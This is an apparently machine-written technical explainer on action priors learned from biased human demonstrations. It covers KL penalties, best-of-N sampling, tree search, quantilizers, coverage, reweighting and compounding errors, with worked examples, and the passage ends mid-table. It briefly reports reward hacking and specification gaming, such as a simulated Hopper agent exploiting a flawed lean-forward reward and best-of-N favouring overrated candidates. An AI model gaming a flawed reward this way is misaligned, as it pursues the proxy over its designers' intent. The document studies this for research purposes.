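# Action priors learned from biased human demonstrations: how far they mislead, and how to limit the damage

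## What an action prior is and how systems use it

An action prior is a probability distribution over actions, learned from records of what people did, that an AI system uses to guide a later stage of learning or search. A chess program can start from the moves human players make, a robot from the motions of people who steered its arm, and a chatbot from text people wrote. Most legal chess moves and most random arm movements are useless, and human records let the system skip most of these without trying them. But the system also inherits the errors and gaps in the records, and the later stage may never reveal them if it tries only actions the prior rates as likely.

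### From demonstrations to a prior

A situation, or "state" in the technical literature, is the information the system has when it chooses, such as a board position, a camera image with an instruction, or the text so far. An action is one of the options available in that situation, such as a move, a motor command or the next word. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways a human expert can teach such a system, by scoring its behaviour or by demonstrating the task. The scores are called rewards, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person took in them.

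The people behind the records have a policy too, the demonstrator policy π_D: the true probabilities with which they choose each action in each situation. Nobody observes π_D directly. Behavioural cloning estimates it by supervised learning, in which a model sees a situation from the records and learns to predict what the person did. The result can serve as an action prior, written π0. Where there are few enough situations and actions to list in a table, cloning is just counting, and Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, give the formula:

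π0(a | s) = T(s, a) / T(s) if T(s) > 0, and 1 / (number of actions) if T(s) = 0

Here T(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrators took action a in situation s, and T(s) is the number of times they visited s. Robots and language models rarely encounter exactly the same situation twice, so in practice a neural network replaces the table of counts and applies what it learned to similar situations.

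The formula gives a uniform prior for a situation that nobody visited, but a single visit is enough to make the prior completely certain. The action that person took then gets probability 1, and every other action gets 0.

By one standard, this estimator is close to the best available. With S situations, H steps per episode and T demonstrations, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrators' by at most the order of H²S·log T / T, a bound that Wagenmaker and colleagues take from earlier work. No other method can guarantee much better from the same data without seeing rewards. That is good enough if the clone itself is what will be run. But an action prior is the input to a further process, where wrongly giving an action zero probability can do lasting damage.

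### Ten actions

For example, suppose demonstrators visited a situation with ten possible actions 1,000 times. Action B is better than action A, but they chose A 900 times, B once, and one of the other eight actions the remaining 99 times. The prior therefore gives 0.9 to A, 0.001 to B, and 0.099 to the other eight combined, or about 0.0124 each if the split is even.

B is the least likely of the ten actions, about twelve times less likely than any of the eight middle-ranked ones. Its probability comes from a single visit, and π0(B) would be zero if that person had done something else.

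To say how far another policy π departs from the prior, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the actions that π takes, of the logarithm of π(a) / π0(a), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural:

- Always choosing A: KL = ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats.
- Always choosing B: KL = ln(1 / 0.001) ≈ 6.91 nats.

If π0(B) were zero, the second figure would be infinite. The measure is large when a policy uses actions that the prior makes improbable, but small when a policy only stops using some actions. For example, a policy that never uses B or the other eight actions is only 0.11 nats from the prior.

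Coverage is the degree to which the prior gives usable probability to the actions that are needed. Wagenmaker and colleagues define a version of it with the demonstrators as the standard: a policy has coverage γ if it gives every action at least γ times the probability that π_D gives it. Suppose the demonstrators really choose B 2% of the time, and the records are faulty:

- Coverage: γ is at most 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05.
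- Sampling cost: B turns up once in 1,000 draws on average instead of once in 50, a factor of 1/γ = 20.

Such a gap almost always comes from a systematic fault rather than chance, since 1,000 honest visits should contain about twenty Bs. But if the demonstrators truly choose B once in 1,000 times, this version of coverage can give a perfect score, γ = 1, even though B is exactly as hard to find as before.

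### Five ways to use a prior

Developers most often use the cloned policy as a starting point for finetuning, usually by reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues do this with robots, in simulation and on real manipulation tasks. In language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) starts from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after pretraining and supervised finetuning, before any reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experimenters generate candidate answers for people to compare by sampling each token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's five most probable. Keeping only the five most probable actions in the ten-action example would remove B before the feedback began.

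A prior can also limit how far training moves a policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the prior. The optimal policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement in RLHF, in which the policy writes responses, a learned reward model scores them, and a reference model supplies the penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares training runs of the 32-billion-parameter language model Olmo at β = 0.02 and β = 0. At β = 0.02, the penalty would be about 0.14 units of reward for always choosing B and 0.002 for always choosing A. The penalty for B is the same whether B is excellent or disastrous. *MONA* (2025) makes roughly this objection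 in a table of safety methods, which lists a distance "unrelated to risk" among the shortcomings of keeping a policy close to a safe initial one.

Best-of-N sampling filters the prior's outputs without changing the prior. *DiVeR* (2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model proposes N short sequences of commands, a learned verifier scores each one, and the robot executes the top scorer. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar method with a fixed robot policy called π0.5 (unrelated to the symbol π0 here), and trains its selector on the outcomes of earlier attempts. The verifier in *RoboMonkey* (2025) instead learned from synthetic comparisons that favour whichever candidate is closer to the demonstrated action, so the demonstrations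 influence both the proposals and their scores. A verifier of that type would tend to give B a low score because it differs from what people did, even when B was among the candidates.

Games use the prior as a weight in tree search, which explores possible continuations before it commits to a move. At each position the search follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

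where Q is the average result of the action so far, P is the prior and c is a constant. At equal visit counts, A's exploration bonus is 900 times B's. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, combined this kind of search with supervised learning from 30 million human expert positions and with self-play. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess program, Allie, whose prior and position values both come only from human games, 91 million of them. A more recent chess system turns the arrangement round. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, lets a frozen model of human play nominate 16 moves, has a conventional engine evaluate only those, and adjusts the human probabilities in the light of the result. The move that the human actually played falls inside the 16 in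 99.7% of decisions even among players rated above 3000. That is excellent coverage for predicting people, which is Carlson's aim. It does not settle how often the strongest move falls outside.

The last use, the quantilizer, comes from AI safety theory. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the prior's probability mass, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the single best action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it because an optimiser can go badly wrong when its goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior. With q = 0.1 and a score that ranks B first and A second, it would choose B 1% of the time and A 99%.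 *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers built from human demonstrations on two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and Hopper, and on the Atari game Video Pinball.

### Biased compared with what?

Demonstrations are biased when they differ systematically from the behaviour that the prior is meant to represent. The bias can come from who took part, what they could see, or which data were later filtered out. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong behaviour. This definition leaves open what the prior is meant to represent, and there are at least three candidates: the behaviour of the wider population, competent behaviour, and the behaviour that the reward favours.

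Chess records show that data can represent players accurately and still be a poor guide to good play. The online blitz games that Zhang and colleagues collected leaned towards weak players, so they thinned the data until every 100-point band of skill had roughly the same number of games. This made the data less representative of who plays chess online but a better guide to good play. Carlson found that computer-run accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the data in the raw records of moves by players rated above 3000. He removed these accounts, which is necessary for predicting human moves, but someone who wanted the strongest possible prior might well have kept the computers' moves and removed the humans' moves.

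Reward can be the least trustworthy of the three standards, though it is the most tempting because it comes as a number. In Carey's version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to stay up and move forward, but he rewarded it for how far it leaned forward. The agent that optimised this reward leaned forward and fell over. Measured against that reward, people who demonstrated proper hopping were "biased", but their bias favoured the intended behaviour. A gap between what the prior favours and what the reward favours is therefore evidence that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In the ten-action example, B is better by the standard the designers care about, whether or not the reward favours it.

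### Two opposite errors

A biased prior can put too little probability on good actions. For example, if a system draws 100 actions from the prior, the chance that B appears at least once is about 10%. If B is not among them, even a perfect verifier cannot select it.

A prior can also put too much probability on harmful actions, and even a small probability can be too much. Suppose one of the eight minor actions is harmful and the score mistakenly ranks it first. A plain imitator would take it about 1.2% of the time. In a batch of 100 samples, it appears with probability 71%, and best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case with three possible outputs. The worst has a prior probability of only 0.02 and a true acceptability of 0.4, against 0.9 for the best, yet a flawed reward scores the worst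 0.64 and the best 0.62. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples from the base policy, because a large N makes untypical samples more likely to appear. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, in robot policies, selection increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too optimistic as N grows.

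A system cannot separate the two kinds of action by probability alone. In the ten-action example, the harmful action is about twelve times as likely as B, so any cut-off strict enough to remove the harmful action also removes B.

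## How bias enters human demonstrations

Human demonstrations can mislead in five main ways. The people, tasks or situations recorded may not match those the system will serve. The demonstrators may all share a mistake or a habit. They may act on information that the recording leaves out. Someone may remove failed attempts before training. The records may mix demonstrations by experts and beginners. Any of these can distort the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

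### Sampling error and bias

Suppose a kitchen robot learns from 1,000 demonstrations how to hand someone a cup. Its users fall into two groups of equal size. The first group offers the cup handle-first 90% of the time and the second group 30%, so the average across all users is 60%. But the first group supplied 800 of the demonstrations, so the cloned prior gives handle-first a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

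The 78% figure is subject to two errors. Sampling error comes from having only 1,000 demonstrations. It is typically √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, and falls to 0.13 points with 100,000 demonstrations. Bias is the 18-point gap between 78% and 60%, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce it if the second group still supplies only a fifth of the data.

Reweighting can close the gap. Developers multiply each demonstration's contribution by its group's share of the users, divided by its group's share of the records:

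- First group: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- Second group: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

Each group now counts as 500 demonstrations, and the prior comes out at 60%. The price is more noise, because a fifth of the records now carries half the weight. A standard measure of this price is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

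So the reweighted estimate is about as noisy as one from 640 properly balanced demonstrations. The extra noise is acceptable here, but it affects rare actions more than the average. In the ten-action example, B's entire probability came from one visit. With the same weights, π0(B) would rise from 0.001 to 0.0025 if the person who made that visit belonged to the under-represented group, and fall to 0.000625 otherwise.

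### Tasks and situations in the wrong proportions

A dataset with the same number of demonstrations for every task can still give some tasks more weight in training. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, supplies 200 demonstrations per task, but Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that the tasks take 6.6 minutes on average and the longest take about 14. Behavior cloning trains on individual moments rather than whole demonstrations, so the longest tasks get about twice the weight of an average one unless developers adjust for length.

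Over-recording one room of a house can affect the probabilities a neural network learns for another, because the network uses the same parameters everywhere and training fits them best where most of the data lie. It would hardly matter if the prior were a table of counts, because the formula for π0(a | s) divides by the number of visits to each situation, so extra recordings in one room would not change the probabilities in another.

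In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues isolated this effect in a small grid world with four rooms. Every recorded action came from the expert. The researchers changed only how often each room, or each direction of movement, appeared in the data, as if cameras in different rooms recorded at different rates. When they altered the proportions of room 3, plain cloning reached a normalised score of 88.5, and 55.3 on a measure of its worst 25% of results.

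The remedy looks for the mix of situations on which the clone does worst and trains the clone on that mix, so nobody needs to know the right proportions. The search is limited to mixes that some policy could produce by moving through the rooms, and it penalizes mixes that depart too far from the recorded data. In the room 3 test, this raised the score to 95.0 and the worst-25% figure to 80.2. A rival reweighting method scored 94.2 and 76.8, within the margin of error, so the evidence for reweighting is stronger than the evidence for this version of it.

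### Mistakes and habits that everyone shares

Reweighting the demonstrators does not help when they all make the same mistake, and neither does adding more people who make it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a policy on the pooled recordings by behavioural cloning. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, and the cloned policy crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre.

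Hong and colleagues also simulated some errors that psychologists have documented. One is myopia, or giving too much weight to rewards that come soon. If a reward of 10 lies twenty steps away and a reward of 1 lies one step away, someone who discounts by 1% per step values them at 8.2 and 0.99, and heads for the larger one. With a discount of 20% per step, the values are 0.12 and 0.8, so the person stops at the smaller one. Another error is the illusion of control, which they simulated in a grid world where the agent moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. A demonstrator who underestimates that risk heads past deadly lava to a distant goal, even though a safe stopping point is close by.

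Developers can correct such an error if they can describe it. Hong and colleagues studied systems that infer what people want from their actions. They proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the real human policy and the assumed one. Without that condition, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their experiments, with both simulated and real biases, appeared to fit the bounded case. But behavioral cloning has no model of the person to improve, and it copies the crash along with the rest of the demonstration.

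Recording equipment can bias every demonstration in the same way. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that the controls used for the BEHAVIOR recordings do not let an operator move the robot's four torso joints independently. One control moves the torso along a fixed path from upright to bent, and another adds a tilt. All 211 million recorded frames follow this pattern. The team built the same restriction into their model, which makes learning easier but prevents the model from producing any other torso posture.

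Systematic errors in demonstrations can do more harm than random ones. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) deliberately added defects to 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place task and trained every policy on 150 demonstrations. When the defective demonstrations released the object on the way to the goal, policies succeeded 36.0% of the time, against 62.7% with clean data. In another test with milder defects, such as shaky movements, detours and recordings cut short, they succeeded 55.3% of the time, against 72.0% with clean data.

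Bedi argues that shaking averages out, while a wrong action at a fixed point in the task does not. That is right in principle, but the milder defects still lowered performance by 17 points at this sample size, and some of them, such as cutting a recording in half, are not random noise. The study used three training runs per condition and a very simple simulator, so the exact gaps are provisional.

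### What the person knew and the record leaves out

A driver hears a siren and brakes, but the recording has no sound. Suppose this happens in 5% of frames that otherwise look identical. A model trained to imitate the driver can only learn the average, so it gives braking a probability of 5% in all of them, which is far too low when there is a siren and needlessly high when there isn't. Adding more silent recordings would not correct this error.

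The problem is worse when the recording contains something that accompanies the action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for many frames, the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and a clone trained on this footage learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone never starts braking. A clone trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn to watch for pedestrians instead.

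The usual check on a trained model, testing its predictions on demonstrations held back from training, does not catch this, because the false cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the screen in the Atari game Pong. The clone became better at predicting held-out expert moves and worse at playing. They also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, which compared a clone that saw the car's recent path with one that did not:

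| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but every driving measure points the same way, and against the prediction score.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes testing the possible causes. With n separate inputs, the expert might be basing choices on any of 2ⁿ subsets. The method trains one network that can work with any subset, then either lets it act to see which subsets earn the most reward, or asks the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. Both options need information beyond the original records. That seems unavoidable, because recorded behaviour alone generally can't show which of two things that always occur together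 is the cause.

Later work extends the idea from brake lights to missing information in general. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden variable that affects both the braking and the light. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a household example in which a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, in which case it will grasp the cup successfully only while the bowl stays beside it.

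Human demonstrators use memory, which makes the diagnosis harder. Larchenko et al. (2025) point out that a robot holding a radio looks the same at the start of a task as at the end. The human operator knows whether the job is done, but a single camera image doesn't show it. They added a component that estimates the current stage of the task and passes it to the policy. A policy without access to the past lacks information that guided the person, but adding that history can give the clone a false cue. Running the policy is the only dependable way to find out which effect is larger.

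### Records of success only

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes most robot datasets as strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, with failed, near-failed and clumsy attempts often discarded. There is a decent reason for this. If developers keep only successes, the probability of each action in the remaining records is

π_D(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

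Discarding failed demonstrations makes actions that usually lead to failure rarer in the data, which is what most people would want. Suppose operators take a risky shortcut half of the time and it works half of the time, while the slow route always works. Discarding the failures reduces the shortcut's share from a half to a third.

But filtering out failed attempts also changes which situations remain in the data. If 95% of attempts succeed from an ordinary position and only 30% succeed after the robot has dropped something, the filter keeps 95% of the ordinary records but only 30% of those made after a drop. A rule that also removes near-failures, or an operator who restarts the recording after each fumble, can remove that remaining 30%. The cloned policy is then trained on many clean demonstrations and almost no examples of recovering from a mistake.

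*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often recoveries and corrections appear in DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations. In a 1% sample, only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, which is a return to an earlier, familiar position. Corrections, in which the operator continues towards the goal from a bad position, appeared in 16.58%.

Robots can learn some recovery behavior without demonstrations of recovery, and hand-written rules can supply more. The 2025 BEHAVIOR entry was trained only on successful demonstrations, and its team lists the lack of recovery demonstrations among their main difficulties. They added hand-written rules for common failures, such as an accidentally closed gripper. They also noticed that a model trained on all 50 tasks would pick up fallen objects, which the demonstrations for the single task didn't show. They guess that other tasks happened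 to include similar positions. They say they were trying to win a contest and ran few controlled comparisons.

Other researchers now collect the missing recovery demonstrations directly. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) contains 3,184 recovery episodes, in which four operators started from 413 failure scenarios and returned to the original task.

### Pooling people of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the standard comparison between one expert's demonstrations and those of a mixed group in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, and released their data as Robomimic. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. Six operators gave another 300, 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On Square, where a simulated arm must fit a square nut over a rod, plain cloning succeeded 78.7%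 of the time with the expert's data and 52.7% with the larger mixed set.

It is tempting to conclude that the beginners' data did the damage. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this by starting from the 100 demonstrations of the two experienced operators and adding 100 from another pair:

| Training data for Square | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced only (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
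| Experienced + adequate (200) | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Experienced + inexperienced (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The inexperienced operators' data lowered plain cloning's performance by 12 points. But it improved the performance of a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier in the episode, by 7 points, almost as much as the adequate operators' data did. So whether a demonstration is harmful depends partly on the model trained on it. A model with memory can perhaps infer from the last few seconds what sort of movement is under way, whereas a model without memory has to blend the actions of everyone who passed through the same position.

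Recent attempts to pick out the good demonstrations have not gone especially well. *CUPID* (2025) warns that even demonstrations that all succeed can harm a policy, and that intuitive measures of quality sometimes do worse than choosing at random. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, tested a range of selection methods on the mixed Robomimic data, with 267 training runs in their main experiments. They used Diffusion Policy, a newer type of model that can represent several ways of doing the same thing. On Square:

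- All 300 demonstrations: 79.7%.
- The shortest 150: 76.5%, against 70.7% for a random 150.
- The shortest 75: 63.0%, against 62.5% for a random 75.
- The 75 that one adapted diversity measure ranked highest: 41.7%.

No selection was significantly better than using all the demonstrations, although gains of a few points remain possible. The most surprising result is that the 75 shortest demonstrations were no better than a random draw, even though 60 of them came from the experienced pair and only three from the inexperienced pair. Selecting by the diversity measure instead kept 51 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair and two from the experienced pair.

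Slow demonstrators also have more influence when training weights every step equally, because their demonstrations contain more steps. The 75 demonstrations that the diversity measure chose averaged 403 steps, and the shortest 75 averaged 159, so a demonstration in the first group has, on average, about two and a half times the influence of one in the second.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that even a small share of poor demonstrations can do disproportionate damage when developers finetune a trained policy, and proposes ranking demonstrations by the frequencies in their movement. Xu and colleagues tested one such score and showed algebraically that it depends only on the length of the episode and the arm's squared positions. Shuffling the positions would leave the score unchanged, so it can't detect shaky movement. On the Square task,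 it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length.

In one test, Bedi used faulty demonstrations in which the object was dropped, and found that a smoothness score tended to rate them above the good ones. The most successful method compared the positions the arm passed through with those in similar demonstrations. It raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, less than halfway back to the 62.7% reached with clean data.

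### Where reweighting stops working

Weights can only change the proportions of what is already in the records. In the cup example, suppose the second group had given only 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations. Each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would drop from 640 to about 40. If the group had given only one demonstration, its weight would be 500 and the effective sample size would be 4, and if it had given none, the formula would divide by zero.

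Reweighting demonstrations cannot recover an action that was never recorded in a given situation. In cloning by counting, an action's probability is its weighted count divided by the weighted total for that situation, so an action with a count of zero keeps a probability of zero under any finite weights. No weighting of the 211 million BEHAVIOR frames can yield a torso posture that the controls don't allow. A neural network may still give some probability to an unrecorded action because it resembles a recorded one, but that probability comes from the network's estimate of similarity, not from evidence about what people do.

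Even when everything appears at least once, developers setting the weights need to know which group each demonstration belongs to, what the right shares are, and whether the few recorded members of a group are typical of it. When nobody knows the shares, a second model can estimate them. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) combines a small set of expert demonstrations with a large, inexpensive set from novices or partly trained agents. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and each example gets the weight d / (1 − d), where d is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the example came from the expert. An example with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with d = 0.99 gets 99, so a small error in d near 1 changes the weight greatly. Yoon and Seo warn that such weights become unreliable when expert data are scarce, and they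 add a term that steadies the classifier. The novice data widen the range of situations covered, while the weights only affect how much the robot copies from those data.

### How small errors compound

Situations missing from the demonstrations matter because a cloned policy can reach them through its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and the first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstrator went, from which it never returns. The chance of completing an episode of H steps without a mistake is (1 − ε)^H. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, that chance is 37%, and the policy spends about 368 steps off course on average. When εH is much smaller than 1, the expected loss is about εH²/2 steps, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss. The H² in the earlier bound on cloning arises in the same way.

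If the policy can get back on course within ten steps, it still makes about one mistake per episode but loses about ten steps instead of 368.

Corrective demonstrations teach a policy to recover from its mistakes. In the classic method, DAgger, developers run the cloned policy, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the data and train again. HG-DAgger, a version designed for human operators, lets a person watch the robot and take over when things go wrong. Either way, the situations in the new data depend on the policy's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues argue that this matters because people who stage failures in advance may miss the ones a particular policy will run into.

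Hu and colleagues add two rules. First, the operator who takes over must return the robot to a familiar position before completing the current step. Second, the episode ends once that step is complete, so operators don't spend effort recording later steps from positions the robot would not have reached by itself. Returning to a familiar position is often easier to learn than finishing from an awkward one, and it gives the robot another try. If a step works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, three attempts all fail only 6.4% of the time.

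With five hours of data, their robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials. They compare this with two earlier systems that reached 75.0% with about 89 hours and roughly 63.6% with 116 hours. The small lead in success rate means little because the robots and models differed and the test had 60 trials, but the difference in data is hard to dismiss. In a cleaner comparison on their own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary full demonstrations and consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

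Many quality filters select for short, efficient recordings and would have deleted the recovery segments that led to this result, because those segments make demonstrations longer and sometimes undo progress.

Corrective demonstrations can also be biased, because people provide them. They add situations that were missing from the records, but the corrector's judgement may be no better than the original demonstrator's. Someone who misjudges gravity in Lunar Lander will take over too late and teach the policy the same mistake again.

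## What happens when the prior gives good actions little or no probability

A good action is harder to select when the prior gives it too little probability. With a KL penalty, the action needs a larger reward advantage over its rivals, while best-of-N sampling needs more draws to find it. If the prior gives the action zero probability, no finite reward or number of draws is enough.

### The reward threshold under a KL penalty

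Written out for a single situation, the quantity that training maximises under a KL penalty is

Σ π(a)·r(a) − β·Σ π(a)·ln(π(a) / π0(a))

where r(a) is the reward for action a and both sums run over all actions. The solution, given in words earlier, is

π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β·ln(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β·ln Z. Putting that into the first formula cancels π0 and leaves

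β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*)

where KL(π, π*) is the divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

Dividing the solution for B by the solution for A removes Z:

π*(B) / π*(A) = (π0(B) / π0(A)) · exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

So B ends up more likely than A only if

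r(B) − r(A) > β·ln(π0(A) / π0(B))

In the ten-action example, suppose β = 0.1 and the rewards are 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for the other eight actions:

| Action | Prior | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Prior × exp(reward/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 403 | 363 | 94.3% |
| B | 0.001 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Other eight | 0.099 | 0 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.03% |

Training makes B 57 times as likely, but the policy still chooses A 94% of the time. B's reward would have to exceed A's by 0.1 × ln 900 = 0.68 for the policy to choose them equally often, and it exceeds A's by only 0.4. If rewards can't exceed 1, a gap of 0.68 is possible only if A's reward is 0.32 or less.

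This is the correct answer to the problem the developers set. A policy that always chose B would receive a reward of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. Always choosing A gives a reward of 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.01, for a total of 0.59.

Reducing β to 0.02 lowers the threshold to 0.14, and B then gets almost all the probability. But a smaller β lowers the threshold for every action, including any whose reward is too high. At β = 0.1, each of the eight minor actions needs an advantage of only 0.43 over A, because its prior probability is about twelve times B's. The penalty therefore suppresses B more than it would suppress a harmful action among those eight.

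If π0(B) is zero, the solution multiplies zero by a finite number, so B's probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into the prior would make π0(B) positive, so the reward could affect B's probability.

The threshold also grows with the number of unusual choices. If a good answer needs five choices in a row that are each 900 times less likely than the usual one, and the only reward comes at the end, the threshold is 5 × 0.68 = 3.4.

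### The cost of drawing the action

Best-of-N sampling has no penalty to overcome, but it needs 1,000 draws on average to see B once. With the same rewards and a scorer that never makes mistakes:

| Draws (N) | Chance that B is among them | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.997 |

The first ten draws mostly help by avoiding the eight useless actions. The average reward then barely rises until N reaches the hundreds, so a developer who tried 10 draws and then 50 might reasonably conclude that more sampling would waste money.

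Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop a general theory of this problem for language models. They compare a model with a target policy that does the task well. The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. If the target always chooses B, which has probability 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the profile is 1 up to N = 1,000 and 0 beyond it. They prove that when the number of draws is proportional to N, the reward that best-of-N loses relative to the target is of the same order as the profile at N. A small profile at N is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

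KL divergence gives a much cruder estimate of the number of draws needed. A bound based on it suggests that roughly exp(KL/ε) draws are enough to keep the failure rate below ε. For B, with a KL of 6.91 nats and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁰ draws, although 2,302 are enough.

When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL did. Developers who choose among saved versions of a model by how well each predicts the data may therefore pick one that is worse for search.

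The theory mostly concerns how well a model covers the distribution that produced its training data. It assumes that good responses are reasonably common in that distribution, but biased demonstrations can violate this assumption. If 10% of the distribution's responses are correct, an error of ε in covering it becomes an error of up to 10ε on the task. If only 0.1% are correct, which is B's rate in the records, the bound would be 1,000ε.

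Finetuning depends on sampling as well, even with β set to zero. Consider a policy that keeps a separate adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the standard formula for doing so. Basic policy-gradient training changes each action's score, on average, in proportion to π(a) × (r(a) − average reward). The average reward at the start is 0.541:

- A: 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.541) = 0.053
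- B: 0.001 × (1.0 − 0.541) = 0.00046

A's score rises about 116 times as fast as B's, so B's probability falls at first even though B is the best action. Training with exact averages would eventually favour B. But real training uses small samples, and a group of eight draws contains B only 0.8% of the time.

### Confidence where there are no data

Robot actions are usually continuous, like the torque on a joint. For such actions, a cloned policy typically outputs a Gaussian whose mean μ0 and variance σ0² depend on the situation. A Gaussian gives every action a density above zero, so it never rules out a good action completely, but it can give one a very low density.

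Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, showed that a prior cloned from demonstrations can be most certain in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In their experiments, the prior's variance was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them. Cloning trains the network to fit the recorded actions, and nothing in that objective requires a large variance elsewhere.

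For a new policy with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence from the prior is

KL = ln(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²) / (2σ0²) − 1/2

The prior also contributes a term of size |a − μ0| / σ0² to the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to move the policy. Both blow up as σ0² approaches zero. Suppose the new policy has a variance of 0.01 and its mean is 0.3 away from the prior's:

| Prior variance | KL (nats) | Prior's gradient term at the new mean |
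|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 30 |
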